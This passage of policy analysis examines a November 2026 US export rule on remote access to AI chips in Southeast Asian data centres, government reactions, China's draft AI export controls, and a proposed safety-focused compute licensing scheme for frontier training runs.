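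The press release from BIS (2026) says the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The wording reflects a dispute inside the administration. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company suspected of smuggling chips. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China. A company that challenged the rule might argue that the wrong department had used Commerce's powers. A more immediate, practical problem is that BIS has to interpret and enforce a complicated rule that other people wrote.

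### Reactions and enforcement so far

Three days before BIS announced the rule, Malaysia's trade ministry responded to the Megaspeed affair. It said the country welcomed data centres but "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls".

Singapore's government said it was studying the rule and talking to the companies affected. It also wanted to find a way for Singapore companies to keep "trusted access" to advanced chips. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, quotes a spokesperson saying the country doesn't condone companies that use their association with Singapore to circumvent other countries' laws. But Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that American investigators had done little to help its own inquiries despite repeated requests, especially in the case of the American server supplier Super Micro.

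These governments have reasons both to resist the crackdown and to accept it. Chinese customers helped to fill the region's new data centres, and Garekar writes that the crackdown could "snuff out" the boom. But the data centres also need American chips. A permissive country that didn't need them would probably resist more.

The law firm Morrison Foerster expects major effects on a broad set of businesses and suggests that companies comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centres. It also advises operators to consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese customers from the rest. Separation would make compliance easier to check, but it could also help an operator keep each unlinked group of chips below the threshold.

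It is too early to judge the rule by its results. The United States blacklisted Megaspeed four days after the rule took effect, but used a power it already had. Existing services still have until February to get licences. The useful evidence will be how many data centres apply, how many Chinese customers they lose, and whether new customers with obscure owners then rent similar amounts.

### China's draft controls

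China is considering its own export controls, which have a different gap. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restricting 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains.

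Suppose the A-B-C company's parent were Chinese and had a restricted model. It could need permission to copy the weights to the data centre in B and run them there, but it wouldn't need permission to keep the weights in China and sell answers over the internet to customers in C. The American rule closes a gap by covering remote use of chips, whereas the Chinese draft deliberately leaves remote use of models uncovered.

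This makes sense if China mainly wants to keep the technology while still earning money from it. Someone who buys a model's answers doesn't get its weights, although they may be able to train a rival model on enough of those answers. For a safety rule, leaving out the sale of answers would be a large omission, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only the answers.

American law leaves a similar gap for models. OpenAI and Google have been selling model access to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Singapore. The November rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, and models use chips to answer questions, so someone might argue that the rule covers access sold from a data centre in Malaysia. But the rule governs the supply of chips to overseas data centres, so it seems unlikely to cover a model running in the United States. It also formally removed the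 Biden-era export classification for model weights, which the government had never enforced.

### A safety version

Country A could keep most of the rule's structure and change its purpose. A supplier would need a licence before providing a large amount of compute abroad to any group whose ultimate parent or main AI staff are in A. Country A would grant the licence if the developer had met its safety duties and agreed to share its test results. The A-B-C company would then face a safety condition on its training run in B, before it had a model to sell.

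The threshold should be much higher than the American one. Ten thousand B200s total 360 million TPP and could perform 10^26 operations in about 116 days, so a threshold of 100 million TPP would still catch slower runs but exempt most businesses. A should count everything a developer's group rents from all its suppliers. Small evaluations would still fall below the threshold, so A would have to reach them through the parent.

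The clause on changes of use is worth copying almost word for word, because a developer might rent chips to serve customers and then use them to train a new model, or a data centre might replace one tenant with another. The licence should depend on who uses the chips after delivery, and for what, as well as on the original sale. The 90-day deadline for existing services is also sensible, but a safety regulator might forbid new frontier training runs during that period while letting ordinary services continue.

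A should not copy the American rule's exemption for American companies. That exemption makes sense in a rule meant to keep chips from foreign rivals, but a safety rule mainly needs to cover A's own developers. A should also apply the same check everywhere instead of listing risky countries.

Country A can do some of this without controlling any chips. It can require its parent companies to report what they rent, and make cloud providers that do business in A check their customers. But it can't stop a data centre in B from getting new chips unless it has some power over their supply.

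The United States has that power because American companies design most of the best chips and its export rules cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. A European country that copied the rule would have little leverage, because it doesn't sell these chips. A few allies, such as the Netherlands and Japan, do control parts of the supply chain. Some American senators want to compel such allies to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, which suggests that those countries could also contribute to a joint safety rule, or undermine one.

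The United States has the most power over chips before they are delivered, and that power falls as buyers build up stocks. If it restricts supply for too many purposes, it also gives other countries a stronger reason to buy from Huawei or develop their own processors. The rule would not cover a chip that contains no American technology.

The American government may not use its power consistently either. Trump's explanation of the Megaspeed delay suggests that officials may hold back an export restriction to protect relations with China. If other countries relied on American licences to enforce AI safety tests, American officials could relax those tests in a trade deal without consulting those countries.
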